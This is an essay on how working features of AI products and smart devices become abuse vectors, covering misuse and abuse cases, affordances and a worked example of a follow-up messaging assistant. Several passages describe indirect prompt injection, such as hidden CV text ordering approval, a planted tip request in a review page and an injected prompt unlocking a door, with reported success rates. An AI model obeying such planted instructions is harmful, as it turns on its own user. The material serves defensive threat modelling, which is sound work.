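# Innocuous Features of AI Products That Become Abuse Vectors, and How to Find Them

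## What makes a harmless feature open to abuse

Feature abuse is the use of a working product function to harm someone, without breaking into the product. Google's *What is an abuse risk?*, a guide for outside researchers who report problems to the company, gives the example of a social network that lets people import their contacts to see which friends have already joined. A single lookup is harmless, but if the network doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can run them in bulk to build a database of people to target.

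MITRE's *CAPEC-212*, a 2014 entry in a public catalogue of attack patterns, describes an adversary who uses a legitimate capability of an application to cause harm without altering it, and rates the skill required as low. Chatbots and AI assistants have since brought new capabilities that can be misused this way, such as repeating phrases on request, storing facts about people, playing characters, opening links and sending messages.

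An *innocuous feature* is a product function that serves a legitimate purpose and looks harmless when judged by that purpose alone. An *abuse vector* is a sequence of steps by which someone uses a product to harm a target. *Abuse Vectors* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), a study of smart devices in abuse between partners, relatives and housemates, uses the term for the mechanism or path an abuser takes.

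The feature is only one step on the path to abuse. The spammer has to obtain a list of contacts, upload it, record the matches and then write to the people on it. The network's feature is involved only at the upload, where it works just as it does for someone looking for an old classmate, so anyone who inspects it by itself sees only a harmless step. The remedy can also target a different step. A cap on lookups, for example, stops bulk collection without affecting friend-finding. Google advises that features of this kind should often stay switched on, with protections against exploitation at scale.

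### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that extends a text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token (a word or part of one) and adding it. The software around the model gathers the text that goes in and acts on the text that comes out. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into eight stages. The user submits a request. The application looks up its available tools and passes that information to the model with the request. The model, which may also draw on stored memory and collections of documents, produces a plan for using the tools. The application runs them, adds their results to the text, and queries the model again for a final answer, which it shows to the user. The middle stages can repeat before the user sees anything.

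Several parties write the text that goes into the model. The operator, the company that runs the product, usually supplies a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the software places ahead of the user's words. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful and concise financial assistant. A *persona*, the character or role a chatbot is set up to speak as, can be a few more lines of the same kind. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists personas among the things an operator may supply. The user's request comes next, and the rest is material that someone else may have written, such as web pages, emails and search results.

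*Assistant memory* works the same way. The software saves facts or summaries from one conversation and inserts them into the text of a later one. In a *tool call*, the model produces text that names an action, and the application carries it out, sometimes with no person checking. So a persona, a remembered birthday and a web page look quite different to a customer, but all reach the model as input text, and sending an email begins as text the model produces.

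### One stream of text

*Indirect prompt injection* exploits this arrangement. Someone hides instructions in content that an assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text to a CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the system, because the recruiter will feed it the CV.

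This can work because the model receives its instructions and the material it is to read as a single sequence. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that an assistant's sources deserve different levels of trust, yet the software joins them together and the same layers of the model process them all. Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how the signals that controlled the network shared a channel with callers' voices, so a whistle into the receiver could act as a command. AT&T fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, but language models have no equivalent.

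Developers wrap documents in labels and train models to rank instructions by source, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instruction inside a document or tool result as information about the document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as useful but not a hard security boundary. In an experiment reported by Gupta and Tembey, Ye and colleagues measured how far a model's internal state represented injected text as the user's own words. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where that measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This suggests that the model has to work out from the text how much authority each part has, and that a good forgery can change the result.

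Injected text often has no effect. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injections against each of two openly available models; 800 succeeded on one and 569 on the other. They had replaced some failed attacks with reworked versions that succeeded, so these rates don't indicate how often injections succeed in everyday use. The results still show that the presence of an injection is different from its success, though people tend to confuse the two.

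### Neighbouring problems

People confuse feature abuse with four other things, and the confusion has a practical cost, since each calls for a different remedy.

A code vulnerability is a defect that lets an attacker make software do something its makers never intended. In a buffer overflow, for instance, an attacker sends so much data that some of it runs as commands. Programmers can fix the defect without removing any of the product's intended functions. Google distinguishes vulnerabilities, which require a fix, from abuse risks, which are often inherent to the feature.

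In a jailbreak, a user talks a model out of its safeguards. NIST places jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", attacks in which someone deliberately circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has imposed. Someone can abuse a feature without circumventing anything. The spammer with the contact list, for example, met no restriction. Stronger safeguards help against jailbreaks, but not against abuse of a feature that nobody thought needed a safeguard.

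A reminder, a calendar entry or a repeated phrase can be harmful because of who set it and for whom, though a reader who saw it alone may find no cause for alarm. When a user asks how to carry out a violent act and the model explains, the danger is in the content of the answer, and a reader who saw only the answer would recognise it. In the October edition of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives such direct help its own category, in which the assistant causes harm simply by following instructions.

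Plain errors, where a model invents a fact or botches a calculation and nobody intended harm, are separate from abuse. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) lists quality and reliability failures apart from misuse and malicious application. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* likewise exclude false statements that a researcher obtains in their own session. An error can still become a step in an abuse vector once somebody learns how to make the model show it to a victim.

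### Hard cases

Indirect prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It uses two ordinary features, reading a page and sending a message, but it also depends on a weakness in the model. David C calls it a class of vulnerability but argues that developers may never fully remove it. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that a less privileged party can trick into acting on that party's behalf. If he is right, prompt injection can't be clearly classified by a test that separates vulnerabilities from abuse risks according to whether they can be fixed. His recommendations resemble those for feature abuse. He advises restricting what the system can do and, when it processes text from a stranger, giving it only the privileges one would give the stranger.

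The companies have not settled on a classification either. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a reward programme for safety problems that need not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time, but excludes jailbreaks. Google at first took reports of AI issues under its abuse programme, then moved them to a new one, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported in October 2025. The new programme uses a single table of rewards for abuse and security problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

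Injection is best seen as both a weakness and a misuse of features, because the weakness lets the attacker in and the features determine what the attacker can do. An assistant that can only summarise will, at worst, give its user a bad summary, but one connected to a house can do more serious harm. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions among the qualifying reports an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door.

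Missing limits are also hard to classify as flaws. The uncapped contact lookup could be called a design flaw, and Google requires that a report reveal "a design or implementation issue", but the code may match its specification exactly. The flaw, if it is one, is that whoever wrote the specification considered only people looking for their friends.

A third difficulty concerns permission. Stephenson and colleagues describe someone who moved out of an ex-partner's house and kept changing the thermostat remotely. They classify this as unauthorised access because the person no longer had any right to control the device. But the device had no record of the separation. Shared access lasts until somebody revokes it, and the ex-partner had not done so. Remote control and account sharing both worked as designed, so the case counts as feature abuse, even though better access control is part of the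 fix.

### Who can harm whom

Four relations between abuser and target recur with AI products.

A user can harm third parties, people who aren't involved in the interaction. In Google's example, an attacker posts enough fake reviews to shift a listing's rating on Google Maps, which harms the business or its customers. A chatbot user can likewise harm a third party, who may never learn that the conversation took place. Anthropic makes a related distinction between people whose instructions Claude should act on and those, such as third parties, whose interests it should merely take into account.

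A user can also harm the operator. OpenAI invites reports of ways to bypass its controls on automated use or to evade a ban. MITRE's *CAPEC-210*, a broader entry on the abuse of existing functions, includes using up a resource until the service degrades. Users can damage an operator's reputation too, as they did to Microsoft in 2016 by getting its chatbot Tay to repeat offensive statements in public.

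An outsider can harm the user through content, even without an account with the product. The outsider needs what NIST calls "resource control", the power to modify a document or web page that the model will take in. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a page of product reviews. Someone has hidden in the page a false statement that the user agreed to tip its creator, and a request to make the payment.

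The fourth relation is between members of a household. One man in the material Stephenson and colleagues collected had put an Amazon Echo in a shared living room and linked it to his own account. His roommates found they could hear and change his calendar and reminders by speaking to the device. This was a nuisance for him, but the same access lets a controlling partner monitor someone's plans or make purchases in their name.

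Specialists have been slow to study abuse within the home. Moh, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Everyday Misuse of Smart Home Devices*, observe that research often concentrates on skilled outside attackers, and they study friends, relatives and romantic partners instead. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025), in *Threat Me Right*, find that existing tools for threat modelling (working out who might harm whom, and how) suit technical dangers better than interpersonal ones. Google's abuse programme can also miss harm within a household. It counts an abuse risk as significant only if the attack can be scaled up or affects privacy, and it excludes one-off instances, so a person who torments one housemate with alarms at night would not qualify.

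### Why purpose is a poor guide

Product teams describe a feature by what it does for the person who wants it. For example, memory saves you from repeating your preferences. That description includes only one person, but all four relations need at least two. It leaves out the third party and whoever wrote the web page that the assistant reads. The operator appears, if at all, as the provider of a benefit and not as someone who could lose by it. In the household case, "you" implicitly covers everyone within earshot of the speaker, and Stephenson and colleagues note that shared devices assume by default that none of these people is hostile.

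A reviewer who also asks about unintended uses may still miss abuse. Stephenson and colleagues separate a device's primary functions from its secondary ones by asking whether the device would still be usable without them. Recording is a primary function of a security camera, while location reporting is a secondary function of earphones, which still play music without it. In the cases they studied, owners abused primary functions far more often than secondary ones. They used a camera to watch someone, for example, or a thermostat to make a room too cold, which is much how the manufacturer intended those devices to be used. The researchers call this pattern "Intended Use" and consider it the hardest to overcome. Their evidence comes from 162 relevant web pages found with searches about spying and harassment, so it shows how abuse happens but is a weak guide to how often. Still, the abusive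 action in these cases is also the function's purpose, so a reviewer who compares the two will find that they match.

Reviewers overlook many abuse risks even when they are looking for them. Google has its specialists define a threat model for each new product or feature before launch. *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) reports that, in the two years after the company began rewarding such findings, it identified more than 750 previously unknown abuse risks with outside help. The paper does not say how many of these had passed a review before launch, but so many findings make it doubtful that a competent team will notice abuse risks without a method for finding them. A team needs a way to consider the people a feature's description leaves out. The oldest is to write a misuse case, which describes a harmful interaction alongside the intended one.

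## Misuse cases and abuse cases

Many software teams begin a project by writing *use cases*. A use case describes one complete, wanted interaction between a system and its *actors*, the people or other systems around it. *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (McDermott and Fox, 1999) explains the idea with a cash machine. A customer inserts a card, types a PIN, asks for a balance, reads it and takes the card back. The use case also covers what can go wrong. For instance, after three wrong PINs, the machine keeps the card and tells the customer to see a teller.

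Use cases are good for describing what a product should do but bad for describing what should not happen with it. Sindre and Opdahl observed in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases* (2001) that customers seldom state security requirements outright, though they do worry about what might go wrong. Van Deursen and Cannegieter, writing for requirements engineers, attribute this to people's natural tendency to say what they want and their frequent difficulty thinking of what they don't want. A list of use cases therefore leaves out unwanted uses, as a feature's description does, and for the same reason.

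### Abuse cases

McDermott and Fox kept the use case format and defined an *abuse case* as a complete interaction between a system and one or more actors that harms the system, one of the actors or another stakeholder. By "complete" they mean that the harm has happened. Someone who obtains the secret key to a protected session has not yet completed an abuse case, but would complete one by posting the key on a public website. To apply this rule to a working feature, the writer has to continue past the step where the product does its job and describe how someone is harmed.

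An abuse case should also describe the least privilege (access to and control over the system) needed to cause the harm. An intruder with total control of a machine can do anything with it, so the team learns very little from a case that starts there. McDermott and Fox then add the greater privileges an attacker might use, up to the most the team intends to deal with. When the abuse runs through an ordinary feature, the least privilege is usually an ordinary account. Following this rule therefore leads the team to consider housemates and ex-partners, whom research on skilled outside attackers tends to leave out.

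Abuse cases describe actors in more detail than use cases do. If a legitimate user might misbehave, the team creates a separate malicious actor for that role. Every malicious actor gets a profile of resources, skills and long-term objectives. McDermott and Fox's own system was an online laboratory where students practised attacking and defending computers. Its "Script Kiddie" works alone with other people's tools and will spend about 24 hours on a target. Its "Nazgul" has superior skills and an organisation's budget, and may spend 90 days. These profiles help the team decide how strong a defence must be. For example, a 40-bit encryption key might be enough against the Script Kiddie, but not against the Nazgul.

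The team builds the abuse cases in five steps, working one step behind the use cases. First, it identifies the actors, starting with malicious versions of the legitimate ones and then adding intruders. Second, it names the harmful interactions open to each actor, usually in a diagram. Third, once the design has taken shape, it describes each interaction in detail, often as a tree that branches from the system through its components to the abuser's target. Fourth, it checks the level of detail, since two password thefts that differ only in the command shell don't need separate cases. Fifth, it goes back to users and customers to check that every case ends in harm, that a version with the least privilege exists, and that no critical abuse is missing.

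In McDermott and Fox's most detailed case, the Script Kiddie uses ready-made tools to read the laboratory's exercises. The stated harm is that the laboratory's users become responsible for making an attacker more capable. The attacker's privileges range from one-time control of a single student's session to installing altered system software as an administrator. The attacker opens a session, tries to gain more privileges and, if that fails, looks for a program with a flaw that exposes the files. This is mostly a break-in, in line with McDermott and Fox's expectation that abusers would exploit oversights and flaws. Their format can describe an abuse that needs no flaw, but it doesn't prompt the writer to look for one.

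### Misuse cases

Sindre and Opdahl, two Norwegian researchers, define a *misuse case* as a completed sequence of actions that results in loss for the organisation or a particular stakeholder. They draw misuse cases on the same diagram as use cases, with inverted symbols, so that an engineer can connect the two. An arrow labelled "includes" from a misuse case to a use case means that the misuser carries out the use case on the way to the harm. Sindre and Opdahl call the search for these arrows quite important, because attackers can carry out many threats largely through a system's normal functions. In their example of an online shop, one misuse case is flooding the system, and the matching defence is to block repeated registrations.

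Two other relations connect the halves of the diagram. A misuse case *threatens* a use case, and a use case *mitigates* a misuse case. In the shop, flooding threatens registration, and the block on repeated registrations mitigates flooding. Sindre and Opdahl at first labelled the defensive arrows "prevents" and "detects". Røstad writes in *An extended misuse case notation* that they later took "threatens" and "mitigates" from the engineer Ian Alexander. Røstad thinks the softer "mitigates" makes sense because a countermeasure is unlikely to remove a threat entirely.

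The diagram is only an overview. The written description has fields for the misuser's usual path, the conditions that make it possible, the misuser's profile, the worst outcome, what each stakeholder stands to lose, and the "capture points" where the system could stop or notice the misuse. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) lists the absence of consequences from misuse case models as a limitation. This is true of the diagrams, but the written template has fields for consequences. With feature abuse, the consequence is often the only alarming part, and a team that stops at the diagram may leave it out.

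In their 2001 paper, Sindre and Opdahl tell teams to begin with the ordinary users and the functions they want, since a system with nothing to use has nothing to misuse. The team then adds likely misusers and their misuse cases, and finally looks for "includes" arrows. The two researchers later placed misuse cases within a broader process of five steps:

1. Identify the system's critical assets.
2. Set security goals for each asset.
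3. Identify threats to those goals, and the people who might want to cause the harm.
4. Analyse the risk that each threat poses.
5. Write security requirements to deal with the risks.

This process suits a bank or a shop, which knows what it has to protect. It may suit feature abuse less well, because a company listing its critical assets will think of its data and servers before a stranger's peace of mind. The earlier approach, which begins with functions, doesn't require anyone to list the victim's interests as an asset.

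Misuse cases and abuse cases differ mainly in emphasis. McDermott and Fox keep abuse cases in separate diagrams and write more about the attacker, while Sindre and Opdahl put misuse cases in the same diagram as use cases and write more about the actions and possible defences. A misuser may also cause harm by accident, whereas the actors in an abuse case are malicious. The shared diagram is the main advance for finding features that people can abuse, because an engineer can use it to trace a harm back to a function that somebody asked for.

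That link also affects what a function costs. Sindre and Opdahl imagine a function that is useful, inessential and easy to build, but enables a dangerous misuse that only expensive protection can stop. The function's cost includes that protection, so the team may decide to drop the function.

Some functions can be abused but are too important to remove. Røstad describes an emergency override in electronic patient records, which lets hospital staff open a file when there is no time to register the patient on a ward. The override has to be available at all times, so a curious employee can also use it to snoop. Røstad's diagram shows auditing and awareness training as countermeasures. Audits make snooping traceable and training teaches staff what counts as misuse, but neither stops an employee from opening a file.

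### Orphan misuse cases

In *An Anti-Pattern for Misuse Cases*, Dashti and Radomirović (2018) argue that engineers often just draw an oval, write the name of an attack in it and call it a misuse case, and that they learn little from doing so. In their view, a genuine misuse case includes at least one wanted use case, roughly as a program includes a subroutine. They call a misuse case without one an *orphan misuse case*.

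They find orphans throughout the published literature, which tend to be either too specific or too general. The specific ones come from standard lists of attacks on code. One paper gives "inject commands" as a misuse of a bank's account-review function, although command injection could threaten almost any function written in an unsafe language. An example of a general one is "launder money", whose proposed remedy, "check money laundering", only restates the goal. Orphans also appear in Sindre and Opdahl, who list "get privileges" as a misuse of customer registration, and in Røstad, who lists an overflow attack on a box where users type their names.

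Dashti and Radomirović suggest testing for the first kind by imagining the procedure done with pen and paper. Command injection would be impossible, because paper doesn't run commands. Snooping through an emergency override would still be possible, since a nurse could falsely claim an emergency to a records clerk.

Their main reason for the rule is that engineers told to imagine every possible attack face an endless task and tend either to freeze or to recite attacks they already know. A single function gives them somewhere to start. Dashti and Radomirović advise working upwards from each use case rather than starting with an adversary, and keeping misuse cases at the same level of detail as the use cases. They also treat an easy decision as a warning sign. If nobody has had to ask what the adversary can do, what the asset is worth or what a defence would cost, the team is probably ignoring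 the actual system.

Dashti and Radomirović accept that the rule excludes some real dangers. Kidnapping a system administrator, for example, includes no use case, so the analysis will leave it out, along with every flaw in the code. Other techniques have to catch those. The evidence for the rule is also thin. The two report that their students stopped suggesting arbitrary attack names and thought more creatively once they had to include a function, but they leave a proper industrial study to future work. For feature abuse, though, the case for the rule doesn't depend much on such a study, because feature abuse by definition uses at least one of the product's functions.

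### When a fix opens a new misuse

The same paper gives a worked example of the method. A political party's website lets visitors register one account per email address. If someone enters an address that is already registered, the site displays an error.

An adversary tries to register on a political party's site with a public figure's email address and sees an error saying that the address is already registered. The adversary can infer, with some margin of error, that this person has an account and probably sympathises with the party. The registration function works exactly as specified, but the misuse defeats an objective that perhaps nobody wrote down, which is to keep the identity of the site's members private.

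Dashti and Radomirović fix this by having the site send an email to whatever address a visitor enters, so that only the owner of the inbox learns whether the address already has an account. If the address is new, the email contains a link for completing the registration. If it already has an account, the email tells the owner that someone tried to register with it and reminds them that they are a member.

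The site now sends email to any address a visitor types in. An adversary can enter strangers' addresses and make the party's website send them unwanted messages. This second misuse relies on the confirmation email, which exists only because of the first fix. To stop it, the site has to count and limit the messages sent to each address, which complicates the error handling because the site must now keep records. The published example ends there, but the method can be repeated. If the limit is strict, someone could use up the allowance for another person's address and keep that person from registering.

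Alexander's *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements* treats use and misuse cases as moves in a game between attacker and defender, with each round exposing more detailed threats. For example, a carmaker fits locks, a thief learns to short the ignition, and the carmaker adds a lock on the transmission. Unlike the thief, the spammer on the party's website uses the defence as a tool instead of getting around it, so a team that only asks whether its fix can be beaten will miss this kind of abuse.

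Moderation carries the same danger. In another of Dashti and Radomirović's examples, a news site troubled by trolls could have its reporters approve comments before they appear. A rogue reporter could then block comments that challenge the reporter's views. The site could forbid reporters to moderate comments on their own articles, but this would take more staff time, and Dashti and Radomirović leave the choice to the people who run the site. Sindre and Opdahl likewise suggest repeating the analysis once the team has tentatively chosen its defences, while changing them only means revising documents.

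### A misuse case for a messaging assistant

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that sends text messages for its users from the company's own number, with the user's name at the top. It has a "follow up until answered" function, which is useful when, for example, a plumber doesn't call back. The user supplies a phone number and a question, and the assistant asks the question every day, in different words, until it gets a reply.

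The misuse case below uses fields from Sindre and Opdahl's template, together with the kind of actor profile that McDermott and Fox recommend.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Pursue someone who has broken off contact |
| Included use case | Follow up until answered |
| Misuser | A former partner with an ordinary account, no technical skill and plenty of time, who wants to keep a hold over the target |
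| Preconditions | The misuser knows the target's number, and the assistant will write to any number |
| Basic path | The target has blocked the misuser's phone. The misuser gives the assistant a polite question for the target. The assistant sends it from the company's number and repeats it daily. |
| Harm | The target learns every day that the misuser can still get through. Blocking the company's number would also cut off friends who use the assistant. |
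| Wanted guarantee | A recipient can stop all further messages from one sender |

This misuse case is not an orphan, because the wanted function performs nearly all of the misuse. It also passes the pen-and-paper test, since a human secretary could deliver the same daily question. A filter that read the messages one at a time would flag none of them, and the misuser needs only an ordinary account.

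The company decides to put a "report sender" link in every message and to suspend any account that a recipient reports. That ends the daily questions. But the link is also a function, so the team has to ask who might misuse it. The target may use the same assistant, perhaps to arrange pickup times for the children. If the former partner reports one of those messages, the company suspends the target's account, and the target can no longer use the assistant to reach anyone. The former partner could not have done this before the company added the link.

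A narrower fix would be for a report to block only messages from that sender to that recipient, with an employee reading the history before deciding on any suspension. This needs staff, and the company must also decide what the assistant should tell a blocked sender. A notice could provoke the former partner by revealing that the target has acted, but without one, an innocent sender would believe the message had arrived. The error message on the party's website posed much the same problem. A simple reminder feature would now need a reporting system, a review team and a policy on notices, so the company might reasonably conclude that the assistant should send one reminder and stop.

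### Comparisons with attack trees

Experiments have most often compared misuse cases with *attack trees*, diagrams with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Opdahl and Sindre, who had helped develop misuse cases, compared the two methods in two experiments with students, published in 2009. Attack trees tended to help the students identify more threats.

*Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (Karpati et al., 2014) repeated the comparison with practitioners at their own workplace. Attack trees again tended to produce more threats, so the students' result was not merely due to inexperience. Misuse cases tended to lead the practitioners to threats from earlier stages of development, which the student experiments had not found.

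*A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) concludes from this research that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases. That overstates the result if "better" means more than a longer list of threats. A generic attack that would apply to any website adds as much to the count as any other threat, yet Dashti and Radomirović want to remove such entries. The finding about early stages arguably matters more for feature abuse, because a team settles requirements, such as whether an assistant may write to any phone number, long before anyone writes code. However, the experiments compared methods for finding security threats in general, so the claim that misuse cases would do better at finding abuse of working features is a plausible inference.

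Research on related methods gives another reason for caution about counts. Labunets's doctoral thesis on security risk assessment compared a diagram-based method with a text-based one, neither of which was a misuse case. In an experiment with 28 master's students working in groups, the diagram-based method was better for identifying threats. In another, with 29 students working alone, the text-based method was better once the analysis took the quality of the threats into account. The reversal shows how much a ranking can depend on the set-up and on what the researchers measure.

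Who takes part also matters. Meland and colleagues tested bow-tie diagrams, which place an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, on the subject of digital exams. As a group, graduate students with no experience of security modelling found most of the threats that experts found, and some that the experts missed. Students know exams well, and the researchers limit their conclusion to familiar systems with a well-defined scope. People who know a household or a school from the inside might likewise contribute a good deal to a session on misuse cases. The students concentrated on prevention, though, while the experts gave more thought to how to respond afterward. A team that keeps a risky feature because people need it will also want to plan how to respond when someone abuses it.

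Evidence from working teams is scarcer. For a master's thesis, *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), Mæhre introduced the method to a software development team and studied the outcome through workshops and interviews. The team found it easy to learn and use, and the results were good for the time spent. Sindre supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent evaluation. The study shows that developers can adopt misuse cases without much trouble, but with only one team and no other method for comparison, it can't show that they would have missed the same threats otherwise.

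### Functions that nobody can list

All these versions of the method rely on a list of functions. A cash machine's functions fit on a page. A phone's operating system offers app developers so many that, as Dashti and Radomirović concede, analysing their misuse becomes very complex, but someone wrote each of them down. A language model has no such list, because a customer can ask it to draft a eulogy, speak as a landlord or turn a shopping list into a song, and no engineer had to specify any of these as a function.

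A use case also lists the possible courses of an interaction, which are hard to predict when a model is involved. The cash machine always keeps the card after the third wrong PIN. But an assistant that writes a new reminder every day may be polite on Monday and wheedling by Friday, and whoever writes the use case can't list every reminder it might produce.

Writing very broad use cases would not get around this. "Answer the user's request", for example, covers everything a chatbot does. Its misuse case would be "obtain a harmful answer", and the mitigation would be "refuse harmful requests". This misuse case is not an orphan, since it is attached to a use case, but the mitigation only restates the goal. If the use cases were very narrow, the team would never finish writing them.

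The method works best on the software around the model. Developers built the functions that store a fact, open a link, send a message or repeat a task every morning, so a team can list them and write misuse cases for each. These functions also let an assistant reach people outside the conversation. McDermott and Fox suggest giving each finished case to testers with the same skills and resources as its actors. Later stepthrough tests similarly have people play the abuser and the victim. Such testing would also show some of the variation in the model's behaviour that a written case can't capture.

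Indirect prompt injection is still hard to classify. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page relies on a wanted function, reading the page, so the attack counts as a misuse case. But the pen-and-paper test suggests it isn't one. A human secretary who read the page wouldn't normally mistake a sentence in it for an order from the boss, so the attack depends on the technology inside the assistant, and Dashti and Radomirović leave such weaknesses to testing and code inspection. If David C is right that developers may never fully remove this weakness, though, testing won't solve the problem. The team should write the misuse case anyway, while it can still decide which functions to give an assistant that reads strangers' text.

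A model also has abilities that nobody specified, such as repeating whatever a user asks it to repeat. A team won't find these by reading the specification. Users discover them by trying things in the product, so the team can look for them the same way, by seeing what the product lets a user do.

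## Affordances and what an interface invites

People can often do more with a product than its specification lists. Psychologists and designers use the word *affordance* for something an object lets a particular person do in particular circumstances. Because affordances depend on the person, a reviewer looking for them has to ask what a stalker or a bystander could do with the product, as well as what the customer could do.

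### From cliffs to scrollbars

The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of vision. Gibson coined it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on the animal as well as the object, so nobody can work it out by measuring the object alone. Firm, level ground supports a person, while the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a person. A ledge works as a seat if it is about knee-high, so a child needs a lower one than an adult.

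Gibson's idea of affordances included harm from the start. A knife affords cutting and being cut, and a cliff edge affords walking along it and falling off it. Gibson adds that a stone can be a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, so calling it a paperweight doesn't remove its other uses. Naming a product function "find your friends" doesn't remove its other uses either. An affordance also doesn't depend on anyone's current needs. A postbox affords posting a letter even to someone who has none to post, and an uncapped contact lookup affords bulk collection before any spammer has thought of it.

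Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design with a 1988 book, *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, but used it for what a user perceives as possible. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, accepted the blame for the resulting confusion and said he should have written "perceived affordance". He points out that people can click anywhere on a screen, so designers care about whether people expect a click in a certain place to do something useful, which they learn mostly from convention. Norman's *Affordances and Design* adds that some affordances are dangerous and that some are still undiscovered. Designers can largely ignore undiscovered affordances when making a product easy to use, but these matter a great deal for abuse, because one person may find a harmful use that millions of others never notice.

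Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, separated two questions that Norman's first usage had combined, which are whether an action is possible and whether anything indicates that it is. An affordance is *perceptible* when the action is possible and people can see that it is. A pit covered with brush has a *hidden* affordance, since people can fall into it but can't see that. A locked door with a pull handle has a *false* one. In Pan's *Affordances Theory* (2026), a photo that people can enlarge by pinching, but that has no cue showing this, has a hidden affordance, and underlined blue text that does nothing when clicked has a false one.

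Gaver also described *sequential* affordances, where one action reveals the next. A door handle looks graspable, but a person has to grasp it to feel that it turns. In *nested* affordances, one action is a means to a larger one, such as pulling a handle to open a door. The "includes" arrow in a misuse case shows much the same relation, with a wanted function as the means to a harm.

### Degrees of invitation

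*Theorizing Affordances* (Davis and Chouinard, 2016) follows earlier work by Evans and colleagues in distinguishing affordances from features and outcomes. In a chatbot, the button that creates a public link to a conversation is a feature. The possibility that a stranger will read the conversation is an affordance, and a stranger actually reading it is an outcome. Affordances come in degrees, whereas a feature is either present or absent and an outcome either happens or doesn't. The button looks harmless to a team that considers only features, and waiting for outcomes means acting only after someone has been harmed.

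The scale of degrees began with a classroom discussion that Jenny Davis recalled in a 2015 post for The Society Pages. A student asked how a wooden fence differs from a rope around a property, since both keep people out. The class decided that the fence works as an order to stay out and the rope as a polite request. Davis's post proposed four degrees, and the 2016 paper has six, called *mechanisms*.

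| Mechanism | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pushes people towards an action they can still avoid | A speed bump, which makes fast driving uncomfortable |
| Demand | Makes an action a condition of use | A sign-up form that won't continue until the user picks a gender |
| Encourage | Makes an action people may want to take easy and attractive | "Like" and "Share" buttons |
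| Discourage | Leaves an action possible but puts obstacles in its way | An "unsend" option several clicks deep in an email program's settings |
| Refuse | Makes an action unavailable | A car that won't lock while it is parked with the engine running and the key in the ignition |
| Allow | Permits an action without pushing either way | A photo app that leaves the choice of filter to the user |

Verbs such as "demand", "refuse" and "discourage" describe figuratively how strongly a design pushes its users. Davis and Chouinard attribute demands and refusals to an object's designers, and accept that other people can sometimes get around them. For a thief who can start a car without its key, for example, the key requirement is a discouragement rather than a refusal.

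The same design can encourage or discourage a use more strongly for some people than for others, depending on three conditions. *Perception* is knowing that a function exists. Davis and Chouinard didn't know that their email program could unsend a message, so they couldn't use that function. *Dexterity* is the physical and mental skill to use the function. Stairs that encourage one visitor to go up block another who uses a wheelchair. *Cultural and institutional legitimacy* is the support a person has from customs and institutions, such as the licence that lets a driver take a car on the road. These conditions also apply to unintended uses. Teenagers who skateboard on a public staircase know that it can serve as a ramp, have the skill to use it that way and have friends who approve.

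Reviewers can use the model to ask how strongly a design invites a particular abuse, for whom, and when. This is more useful than asking whether a feature can be abused, since nearly every feature can.

A messaging assistant that repeats a question every day until it gets a reply encourages a former partner to keep up contact, since a single instruction produces weeks of messages. It refuses the target any way to stop the messages. The abuse requires almost no dexterity, and a polite question looks legitimate. Perception is the main barrier, because the former partner has to realise that messages from the company's number will get past a block. They are most likely to realise this just after the target has blocked them, so a team should test the feature in that situation.

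The mechanisms also give the team options besides keeping or removing the function. Asking the user to confirm each new message would discourage the abuse, while limiting the assistant to one reminder would refuse it. In the interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Laddapong asked how companies could use the model. Davis suggested that they plan which social goods a system should encourage and identify the groups to whom it would refuse those goods.

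### Chats that became public

In the summer of 2025, people discovered that Google searches could turn up other people's conversations with ChatGPT. A user who wanted to show someone a chat could create a public link to it. The window that displayed the link also had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" in smaller text underneath. Willison (2025) preserved this wording in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*. A chat was supposed to reach search engines only if its owner shared it and then ticked the box. According to Fast Company, OpenAI also warned users not to share sensitive information and let them delete their links at any time.

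Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed more than 4,500 shared conversations, some of them highly personal. CPO Magazine, which treats that figure as an early count, noted that the pages didn't identify the account holder. However, identifying details that users had typed into the chats seemed to remain.

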